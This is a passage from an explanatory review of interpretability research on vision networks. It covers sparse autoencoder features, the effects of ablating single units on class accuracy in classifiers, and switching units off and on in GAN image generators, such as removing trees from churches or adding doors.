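The units with large weights were often those that network dissection would have picked. In conv5, a unit's weight correlated significantly with its own IoU for 82% of concepts. Many units also served several concepts. Unit 66, for example, was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It seems to respond to one thing that the three animals share, though a formula might describe it as "sheep OR horse OR cow".

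Fong and Vedaldi calculated each IoU only on images that contain the concept, so a dog combination's score doesn't fall when it marks regions in images without dogs. Their high scores are therefore not comparable with those from the standard procedure. Learning hundreds of weights from masks also shows only that the layer contains enough information to find dogs, not that later layers combine the units in the same way.

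The advantage of combinations is consistent with the 2017 rotation experiment. That experiment compared single units only with random directions, while Net2Vec searches for a good direction for each concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec needs masks to learn its weights, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to find useful directions. It replaces a layer's original channels with a longer list of learned channels, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

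At each position, the SAE takes the layer's readings x and calculates a list of feature values z, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature, multiplied by that feature's value. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt reading and λ sets the penalty for using features. The first term requires the features to preserve the original information, and the second pushes most of them to zero.

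Suppose a layer has only two units. Trees activate one, cars activate the other, and lamps activate both equally. If both units have an activation of 3, the image could contain a tree and a car or a single lamp. An SAE with a feature for each object would activate the lamp feature, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. This would be wrong whenever a tree and a car produced those activations. The method therefore relies on such combinations being rare, which is also the condition under which a layer can represent more concepts than it has units.

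Each feature has a value at every position, so researchers can arrange its values in a map and score it like an ordinary unit. But SAE features aren't separate parts of the original network. They depend on how the SAE was trained, and a different random starting point can change them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests whether removing matched features from two SAEs has the same effect on the output. In the vision transformer DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passes in layer 11 than in layer 6.

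### How well the learned features match objects

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the last layer of DINOv3, a large vision transformer, without using ADE20K labels. They then checked which features corresponded to labelled objects in ADE20K. For each object class, they used average precision, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the best feature ranked patches showing the object above other patches.

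| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a score of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| k-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |

The SAE did much better than the three older methods, although it found a reasonably good feature for only about a quarter of the classes. Part of its lead may come from having more candidates. The version of principal component analysis in the table had 256 directions, and the best of 16,384 features tends to score higher than the best of 256 even if the typical feature is no better. The number of candidates can't explain the SAE's lead over k-means, which also had 16,384 clusters.

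In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from CLIP and DINOv2 to labels for whole images, including attributes of birds such as a striped belly. Here too, having more candidate features improved the matches, even for an untrained SAE with random weights. To correct for this, they subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's.

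After the correction, groups of up to three features consistently matched labels better than single features. The program built each group by choosing the feature that best matched the label, setting aside the images that feature accounted for, and choosing the next feature to cover the rest. For example, if one feature responds to open umbrellas and another to closed ones, the pair can match "umbrella" well even though neither does alone. Replacing channels with SAE features therefore doesn't guarantee one feature per concept, because training can split a concept among several features, just as it can spread one over several channels.

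On the bird images, every SAE also scored well below a linear probe, a weighted sum that Klotz and colleagues trained directly on the labels. Much of the information about the birds was in the network's output but not in any small group of features.

They then tested the matches on pairs of images that differed in one respect. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene, and people checked the results. A feature matched to "striped belly" should become active when the stripes appear and inactive when they disappear.

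A better match with the labels didn't always mean a better response to these edits. In one type of SAE, which keeps only the 32 largest feature values, the match with the bird labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On scenes, the response declined at large sizes for three of the four types tested. Some features in the larger SAEs may have matched things that usually accompany the labelled attribute, rather than the attribute itself. A high IoU is inconclusive for an ordinary unit for the same reason.

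Klotz and colleagues used one set of activations for each image, so their scores don't measure whether a feature is active in the right place. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) measured this with IoU in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes both images and text. In layer 15, the mean IoU was 0.516 for a standard SAE and 0.594 for a version modified to encourage each feature to be active in one region and cover it fully.

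These figures are far above the usual scores for single units, but they come from an easier test. Liao and colleagues divided each image into regions by grouping nearby patches that the model's own attention mechanism linked strongly, rather than using human masks. They also picked the best region for each feature separately in every image. A feature that matched a dog in one photograph and grass in the next could therefore score highly on both, whereas network dissection would require it to match the same concept throughout. The modified SAE also had an advantage because its training used regions made in the same way as those in the test.

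None of these comparisons tests SAE features against the layer's original channels, so they don't show whether the features match objects better than the channels do. A direct test would score both on the same human masks, with the same share of active pixels, and would correct for the larger number of features. The result would also depend on the layer. There is little reason to expect individual entries in a transformer's residual stream to match objects, so SAE features could outperform them more easily than they could outperform the channels of a convolutional layer after ReLU, where training already favours single units.

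## Removing units from image classifiers

To find out which units a classifier depends on, researchers set a unit's output to zero, without retraining, and compare the network's accuracy on held-out photographs before and after. They can measure overall accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly, or class accuracy, which is the same share within one class. Removing a unit that is essential to one class can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so in a network with 365 classes, if accuracy on one class falls from 100% to zero and nothing else changes, overall accuracy drops by only 0.27 percentage points.

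### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each scene class, they removed the units one at a time and used training photographs to rank them by how much accuracy on that class fell. They then removed whole groups of units and measured the effect on held-out photographs, so chance errors on those photographs could not affect the ranking.

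The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on each class as a two-way choice, such as ski resorts against all other scenes, with both sides weighted equally. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal reduced accuracy the most match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Two-way accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
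| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

Without the top 20 units, the network probably recognises far fewer than half of the ski resorts, even though its two-way accuracy is 53.5%. If a photograph counts as a ski resort only when that class gets the highest of the 365 scores, the network will rarely mistake another scene for a ski resort, so nearly all its errors will be missed ski resorts. On that assumption, the intact network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, the network without the top four units about 28%, and the network without the top 20 about 7%.

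Removing the top 20 units lowered overall accuracy by just 0.7 points. Ski resorts alone can't account for this drop, since getting every image wrong in a previously perfectly recognised class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. Accuracy on other scenes must have fallen too, which makes sense because snow, mountains and trees appear in many of them.

With only the top 20 units left, the network could still separate ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before, although it could hardly identify any other scene. Its two-way accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 77.7%. Each class has 100 held-out photographs, so misclassifying one more ski resort photograph lowers this accuracy by half a point, and the fall could come from as few as seven or eight photographs. Removing some of the least important units even raised accuracy on ski resorts, plausibly because those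 units added evidence for competing scenes.

### The same test on every class

Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Classes rely on different but overlapping combinations of units, and most of the important units are more active on images of the class they support.

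Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is not spurious, because each unit matters to a specific set of classes. The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier depends on a small group of units for each class, but weaker evidence that those units matter because of the objects they match. The researchers picked units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at their labels afterwards. The labels for ski resorts are sensible, but a unit labelled "snow" might help for another reason, such as responding to large bright areas.

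To compare importance with segmentation scores, the researchers also counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important units. With 365 classes, the average was just under three classes per unit. Units that were important to more classes tended to have a higher IoU with their best-matching concept.

Part of this relationship may come from the maximum possible IoU, which is only about 0.055 for an object that appears in a single class and fills a fifth of each picture. The maximum is higher for objects that appear in many scenes, and units that respond to those objects are also more likely to matter to many classes. Separating the two effects would require comparing units whose concepts cover similar areas.

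A different experiment supports the importance ranking without setting any unit to zero. Bau and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a ski resort that were too small to see but caused the network to classify it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas in places where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important to the original class or the target class. This is what we would expect if the class scores depend mainly on those units.

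### Class selectivity and overall performance

Before the ski-resort experiment, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether units with clear preferences are especially important. They did not measure segmentation scores. They used class selectivity, which describes how much more active a unit is on its favourite output class than on the others:

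selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on images of the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. For a convolutional unit, the researchers first averaged the activation map over its positions. If a unit averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on other scenes, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one.

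A unit can match an object well and still have low class selectivity. Most outdoor scenes contain trees, so a unit that responds only to trees might average 3 on forests and 2 on the other classes, for a selectivity of 0.2. The index also ignores how strong the activity is. A unit that averages 0.001 on one class and zero on the rest has a selectivity of 1, although removing it would probably change very little.

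Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They removed units one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on test images from all classes together. Loss is the measure of error that training minimises, and it depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether its answer is right.

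In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers there was none. Removing highly selective units from the ResNet was no more damaging than removing unselective ones. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the tests with mutual information, which gives a high score to a unit that carries information about several classes.

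They had other reasons to doubt that good networks rely on specialised units. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as units were removed at random. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and correct labels, the five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. Batch normalization also made networks more robust to losing units, while lowering the units' class selectivity.

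Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them could mislead people about how a network works. They also noted that they hadn't tested selectivity for features such as objects or textures, so their results might not apply to units labeled by network dissection. The researchers' employer, DeepMind (2018), told general readers that "highly selective individual neurons are no more important than non-selective neurons". That summary leaves out this limitation and the fact that the researchers measured importance by the damage to performance averaged over all classes.

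One possible explanation is that other units can substitute for the selective ones. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, found some support for this in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Images generated to activate a selective unit often activated other units in the same layer even more. They did not find the same pattern in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

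### Beds and waterfalls

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, answered Morcos and colleagues later in 2018 by measuring accuracy separately for each class. The researchers removed units one at a time from AlexNets and ResNet-18s trained on either ImageNet or Places.

Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses account for 0.1 points of the overall drop, so the other 0.1 points must come from smaller changes in other classes.

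Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls had a larger effect on a single class, lowering accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring" also fell. In the ImageNet AlexNet, removing a unit that responds to commercial signs on a white background lowered accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These objects have little in common, but pictures of all three often show lettering on a pale surface. Most of the accuracy loss in the published examples is in classes that fit the images that activate the unit. A few unrelated classes improved slightly.

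Removing a single unit often caused a large loss of accuracy on individual classes. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Yet no single removal in the three convolutional layers tested changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

A unit's worst result among 365 classes will look bad even if its effects are fairly random, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared the units with random directions, using the kind of rotation Bau and colleagues used in 2017. They rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing a unit damaged its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so the class-level damage is partly a property of the network's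 own units. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

### Removing units greedily

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed units in sequence. For each class, they removed the unit whose loss reduced that class's accuracy most, then repeated the search among the remaining units. This greedy search can find a unit that becomes important only after a similar unit is removed. In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues instead ranked all the units once, with the rest of the network intact.

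In the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet, removing five units this way lowered the chosen class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points. For the classes shown individually, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of units at random barely changed accuracy. The layer has 256 units, so each class depends heavily on about 5% of them.

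The two studies agree closely on this, although they used different architectures and measures of accuracy. The 2020 result is stronger in one respect because Bau and colleagues chose the units using one set of photographs and measured the loss of accuracy on another.

### Predicting which units matter

The examples show that some units matter greatly to some classes, but not whether a unit's selectivity or segmentation score predicts this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared several properties of each unit in the Places AlexNet's last convolutional layer with how much removing the unit reduced overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-affected class.

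| Property of the unit | Units with higher values tend to cause | |
|---|---|---|
| | Overall accuracy | Worst-affected class |
| Class selectivity | Less damage | More damage |
| Correlation with a class's predicted probability | Less damage | More damage |
| Highest concept IoU | Less damage | More damage, but the link is weaker |
| Total size of the filter's weights | More damage | More damage |

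The first column of results supports what Morcos and colleagues found. The second shows that removing the same selective units tends to do more damage when measured on the most affected class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker for concept IoU because a unit that matches an object contributes to many classes. For example, a bed unit helps identify both bedrooms and youth hostels, so its effect is less concentrated than that of a unit that responds to only one scene.

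The two sides disagree about how strong the relationship is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the correlation for class selectivity "particularly strong". Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put it at about −0.22, meaning that accuracy tends to fall further when more selective units are removed, and call it relatively weak. "Weak" is the better description, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks. Barrett and colleagues also note that some highly selective units were critical to a class while many others were unimportant.

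Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried to predict which class a unit's removal would damage most. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights. They then trained a simple statistical model on units from the last convolutional layer of three of the networks, to predict the most damaged class from a unit's IoU scores for all the concepts. On units from the other two networks, it predicted the right class 38.67% of the time, compared with 38.28% for a model that used correlations with each class and 38.08% for one that used selectivity for each class.

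With 365 possible answers, all three models did far better than uniform guessing. The IoU model's lead is too small to be meaningful, since the three models got 198, 196 and 195 right out of 512 test cases (256 units in each of two networks). Knowing which objects a unit matches was about as informative as knowing which classes it prefers. An IoU list contains no direct information about scene classes, so the IoU model must have learned links such as the one between beds and bedrooms.

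Training methods that spread information over more units reduced both the damage to individual classes from removing a unit and the match between units and concepts. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues randomly switched off half the last convolutional layer's units at each training step (dropout), the network's accuracy fell by 2 points. Removing a single unit from that layer after training did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a concept. Single units in the preceding layer became more important. Batch normalization also reduced the damage from removing single units.

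### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network could have learned the task equally well without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing how selective units became during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI

The first term is the usual error, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's probability for class c. In the second term, μ_SI is the mean class selectivity of the units, averaged first within each convolutional layer and then across layers. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network for each setting.

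| Network and dataset | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5 times | Fell by 0.5 points |
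| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | Fell by about 1 point |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images only 64 pixels wide, a moderate penalty on selectivity improved the ResNet-18's accuracy. Accuracy fell below its original level only when the penalty pushed mean selectivity to about 0.10 or lower, so these networks can work well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest one reported for this network lowered it to about 25%.

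A network trained with the penalty might keep the same class preferences in combinations of units instead of single ones. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest selectivity. The highest value they could recover fell as the penalty grew, so in most layers the selectivity had not merely moved into combinations of units.

The last two convolutional layers were an exception, because their most selective rotation was about as selective with the penalty as without it. Combinations of units in these layers could still separate the classes clearly, even though the units themselves no longer did. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output may protect these layers. This exception weakens the case against single units in the layers where object detectors are most common.

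The experiment also concerns selectivity for classes, not for objects. A penalised network could still have a tree unit if trees appeared in enough different classes. Leavitt and Morcos didn't score the units against segmentation masks, so their results don't show whether networks can work without object detectors.

### The first epoch of training

Networks learn a lot of class selectivity, even though they seem to need little of it. To investigate why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and measured every unit's selectivity after each epoch (one pass through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch in all four of the network's layer groups. Over the next few epochs, it fell again in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

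They then tested when during training selectivity matters by strongly penalizing it in the first three groups. When the penalty began at the start of training, the network was significantly less accurate. When it began after the first epoch or later, the network did about as well as one with no penalty. A network penalized for only the first few epochs recovered, but this took more than 20 further epochs. Rewarding selectivity during early training didn't help.

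Ranadive and colleagues think that the network behaves almost like a single linear calculation early in training, so later layers can reuse crude class preferences from earlier ones as a shortcut. They found that the layers' representations were much more alike in the first epochs than later, which fits this account. This doesn't prove that the shortcut is what makes early selectivity useful, and they leave the mechanism as an open question.

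They also removed units from ten fully trained networks, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing units in random order in the first three groups of layers, but more in the last group. The selective units in the first three groups may therefore be leftovers from early training, but the networks still rely on those in the last group.

### Which findings conflict

The main results of 2018 are compatible because they answer different questions. Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective units matter more to performance over all classes, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked whether they matter more to the class they affect most. Removing one unit might lower accuracy on a single class by 50 points, while removing another might lower accuracy on each of 50 classes by one point. Both removals have the same effect on overall accuracy, so that measure doesn't show that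 the first unit is far more important to its class.

Averaging accuracy across classes hides less damage to a single class when a network has few classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten, so a 50-point loss in one would lower overall accuracy by five points. If removing selective units from the CIFAR-10 network had regularly done as much damage as removing the waterfall unit, the effect would probably have stood out in the results of Morcos and colleagues. Large class-level effects may be more typical of networks with hundreds of classes, or of units near the output, than of selective units in general.

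Leavitt and Morcos found that a network largely doesn't need to learn selective units to be accurate. This is consistent with the ski-resort result, because a trained network can depend on selective units even if a different network could be accurate without them. Someone who wants to know how a particular trained network recognises ski resorts still needs to look at the units it uses.

Suppressing selectivity from the start of training did harm in Ranadive and colleagues' study but sometimes helped in Leavitt and Morcos's. Much of this difference comes from the strength of the penalty. Ranadive and colleagues found little effect when α was −1, the setting that gave Leavitt and Morcos their best ResNet-18, and clear harm at −10 and −20. Leavitt and Morcos also saw accuracy fall under strong penalties. Ranadive and colleagues, whose study came later, also found that the timing of a strong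 penalty matters.

The findings about the last layers are harder to reconcile. Morcos and colleagues removed single units and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers. Ranadive and colleagues removed growing sets of units and found that removing the most selective units in the last group of layers did more damage than random removal. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues found a similar split in 2018, with selectivity looking unimportant when they removed single units and beneficial when they removed many. This suggests that tests on single units may underestimate the importance of selective units that can replace one another.

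The findings on segmentation scores also seem to conflict. In AlexNet, removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy less. In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU tended to be among the most important units for more classes, which should make their overall effect larger. Both could be true if those units have modest effects on many classes and gains on some classes offset part of the losses on others. The difference could equally come from the architectures or from the way each study measured importance. Scoring and removing the same units in several networks, using both studies' measures, would help settle this.

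### Related tests from 2026

A brief search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no direct repetition of either 2018 experiment, though one may exist. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes the two studies as using different measures of importance, but its own experiments concern individual weights. Several other preprints cover related questions about newer methods or different kinds of selectivity.

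The work closest to network dissection is *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), which links channels to a region of an image and then removes them. The researchers took one photograph of a Birman cat and reconstructed an image from each channel. They ranked the channels by how much of the reconstruction's energy fell on the cat's tail, then used this ranking to remove channels for all the Birman test images. With 70% of the channels removed, the probability given to the correct class was 0.61 if the channels most associated with the tail were removed first, 0.83 if the order was random, and 0.88 if those channels were removed last. A channel's association with the tail therefore predicted its importance, but the test covers only one body part of one breed.

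In two preprints, the units removed were features found by sparse autoencoders, not the network's original channels. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer, removing the features most correlated with a class hurt that class more than a randomly chosen other class. The effect was stronger for features learned from each unit's contribution to the output than for those learned from activations. In the last layers, this difference between classes disappeared even though the features still correlated strongly with their classes, so correlation was not enough to predict what removal would do.

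Single features can also have very small effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight selected features in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing one of them across the whole image lowered the correct class's score, before conversion to a probability, by 0.098 on average, and never changed the predicted class. Suppressing a random feature had almost no effect on the score. The selected features' effect is much weaker than the waterfall unit's, but the preprint suppressed learned features one at a time, and the two networks are very different.

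Results outside ordinary image classification are mixed as well. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that in an audio network, switching off neurons specific to certain classes, such as 26 shared by classical music and jazz, affected those classes more than switching off random neurons did. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a kind of image noise, but restoring those neurons did not improve the reconstructed image.

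## Switching units off and on in image generators

Researchers find out which units an image generator depends on by switching those units off, forcing the same units on, and comparing the resulting images. Bau and colleagues developed this test for Progressive GANs in 2018 and used a slightly different version in 2020.

### The test step by step

Let z be the random numbers that the generator starts from, h the layers up to the one under study, and f the layers after it. The test has four steps:

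1. Run the first layers to get the activation maps r = h(z), then run the rest to get the ordinary picture x = f(r).
2. Choose a set of units U and a set of positions P. Set those units to zero at those positions, leave everything else in r unchanged, and run the later layers again. This gives the ablated picture, xₐ.
3. Return to the original r, set the same units to a high value k at the same positions, and run the later layers. This gives the picture with insertion, xᵢ.
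4. Run the reference segmenter on the pictures and count the object's pixels in each.

All three pictures come from the same random numbers, so any difference between them is due to the intervention.

Setting a unit to zero is a natural way to switch it off, but many values could count as "on". In 2018, Bau and colleagues set each unit to its average activation at positions where the object appears, giving more weight to positions that the object covers more fully. In 2020, Bau and colleagues instead used each unit's activation threshold, which only its top 1% of activations exceed. Each unit reaches such values in normal operation, but the generator may rarely or never produce high values in all the chosen units at once.

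The main experiments change the generator's fourth layer, which has 512 units. In the 2020 church generator, each unit's map in this layer has 8 by 8 positions and the finished picture is 256 by 256 pixels, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. An experimenter can choose roughly where to add a door, but the later layers determine its outline.

### The average causal effect

Bau and colleagues summarise the result as the average causal effect of the units U on a concept c:

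δ = E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)]

Here s_c is the segmenter's yes-or-no mask for the concept, and E is the average over many random pictures and positions. So δ is how much of the concept appears with the units on, minus how much appears with them off.

Suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels in ordinary pictures, 30% when the tree units are on and 4% when they are off. The effect is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. Bau and colleagues divide this by the concept's usual share of the pixels, which gives 0.26/0.10 = 2.6. Without this step, rare objects would seem hard to affect. If doors cover only 1% of the pixels, removing every door would add just 0.01 to the effect.

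The formula adds together two effects that can differ a lot:

δ = (on − ordinary) + (ordinary − off)

A second set of units might raise tree cover to 36% when on and leave it at 10% when off. Its average causal effect is also 0.26, although the generator draws as many trees with the units off as it normally does. The combined number can't show whether the generator depends on the units, so it helps to report the effect of removing them separately, as Bau and colleagues do in most of their examples.

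### Searching for the most effective units

Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers wanted to find the set with the largest effect. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to test.

They made the problem manageable by allowing units to be partly on or off. Each unit u gets a number α_u between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the experiment changes it. At the chosen positions, the two altered pictures become

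x′ₐ = f((1 − α) ⊙ r)

x′ᵢ = f(α ⊙ k + (1 − α) ⊙ r)

where ⊙ means that each unit's activation is multiplied by that unit's own number. For example, if a unit has an activation of 8, k is 20 and α is 0.25, ablation lowers the activation to 6 and insertion raises it to 5 + 6 = 11. With α at 1, these become the full ablation and insertion described above.

A program can now improve α gradually by gradient descent, the same method that trains neural networks. It minimises

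−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises changing many units strongly, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the program uses new random pictures and positions and keeps every α_u between 0 and 1.

Most positions are of little use for this search. In pictures of churches, doors don't appear in the sky or in trees, so changing units there reveals little about which ones produce doors. The program therefore takes half its positions from places where the object appears and half from places where it is absent but would appear if every unit were set to k. To evaluate the final set, Bau and colleagues went back to unbiased sampling, ablating units across the whole image and inserting them at positions chosen uniformly at random.

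The search starts by setting each unit's α in proportion to its segmentation score (IoU) for the concept, with the highest-scoring unit at 1. At the end, the program keeps the 20 units with the largest α.

The final ranking can still differ from the IoU ranking, because the search favours units with a large influence on later layers, regardless of how well they match the object. It can also account for the combined effects of units, whereas IoU scores each unit separately.

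Bau and colleagues compared the search's ranking with the IoU ranking by removing more and more tree units from a church generator. When they followed the search's ranking, removing more units left fewer trees, while the buildings remained. The search should have an advantage here because it optimises the same effect that the comparison measures. But IoU is much simpler to use, and in 2020 Bau and colleagues chose both their tree and door units by IoU alone.

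### Removing trees from churches

In the 2020 experiment, removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 random pictures of churches. The pictures had fewer and smaller trees, but buildings and other objects stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

The twenty units make up less than 4% of the layer, but the generator draws less than half as many tree pixels without them, which is strong evidence that they help produce trees. The segmenter could also be finding fewer tree pixels because the trees had become too distorted to recognise, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation if the pictures still look realistic. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units in the layer must also carry information about trees.

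Where a tree disappeared, the generator often drew the walls and windows that would have been behind it. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator seems to compute more detail than the final picture needs, including hidden parts of the building. They take this as a sign that it has learned the structure of scenes as well as patterns in visible pixels.

Another explanation is that the wall didn't exist until the tree units were turned off. The later layers run again after the ablation, and they might fill the gap with whatever usually appears beside a wall. Researchers could test this by checking whether the building units were already active behind the tree before the ablation. If so, the hidden wall was part of the original computation; otherwise, the later layers probably added it.

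### Objects that are hard to remove

Some objects are much harder to remove than others. In 2018, Bau and colleagues used their search to find 20 units for each of five kinds of object in a generator of conference room pictures. They then switched off each set of units while generating 1,000 random pictures. This erased most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely disappeared.

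How easily an object can be removed also depends on the type of scene. The researchers switched off 20 window units in generators trained on five kinds of scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes, the windows shrank or became fewer, or the generator replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

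Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when it is practically essential to that type of scene. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so nearly every training picture of a bedroom would contain one. If they are right, later layers might restore the missing object based on the rest of the scene.

However, the generator might use more units for its most common objects. In the fourth layer of a living-room generator, 65 units match sofas, so removing 20 units would leave at least 45 of them. Removing larger and larger sets could help distinguish these explanations. If chairs disappear once 60 units are gone, the generator probably used more units for them than for people or curtains, but if they remain after every chair unit is gone, it is more likely to be restoring them from context.

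Turning off a well-matched unit can also leave the object in place. The 2020 kitchen generator often produces large windows without activating its window unit, unit 314, and setting the unit to zero in those pictures would change almost nothing. A unit can therefore help produce an object in some pictures but not in others, and an average over many pictures would not show this difference.

### Adding doors

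To test whether they could insert doors, Bau and colleagues turned on 20 door units at single positions in pictures of churches. In 2020, they repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures and used a segmenter to count the new door pixels.

The results of the 2018 experiment depended heavily on the position. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window. Bricks were also a good place for a door. If the position already had a door, the insertion could make it larger. Adding a door to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible.

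The new doors also varied, even though the researchers set the units to the same values each time. Each door had a size, style and orientation that suited its building, so the door units don't contain a fixed picture of a door. They seem to signal that a door should appear, and the later layers use the surroundings to determine how it looks.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues followed this effect through the generator. They turned on the door units at different positions in layer 4 and measured how much each later layer changed, relative to its normal level of activity. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows that the later layers respond differently to the same intervention depending on where it happens, but the researchers leave open how those layers suppress a door in the sky.

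The failed insertions also show that turning on the door units produces a door only if the unchanged units in the rest of the layer represent a suitable place for one. Averaging over all positions would make the door units look weak, although they have a large effect on a building.

Bau and colleagues used the same method to build a painting program. The user picks a concept, such as a dome, and brushes over part of a generated picture. The program turns on 20 units for that concept at the brushed positions, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. In one example, the generator replaced a church's steeple with a dome that fit the building.

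### Removing units linked to visual defects

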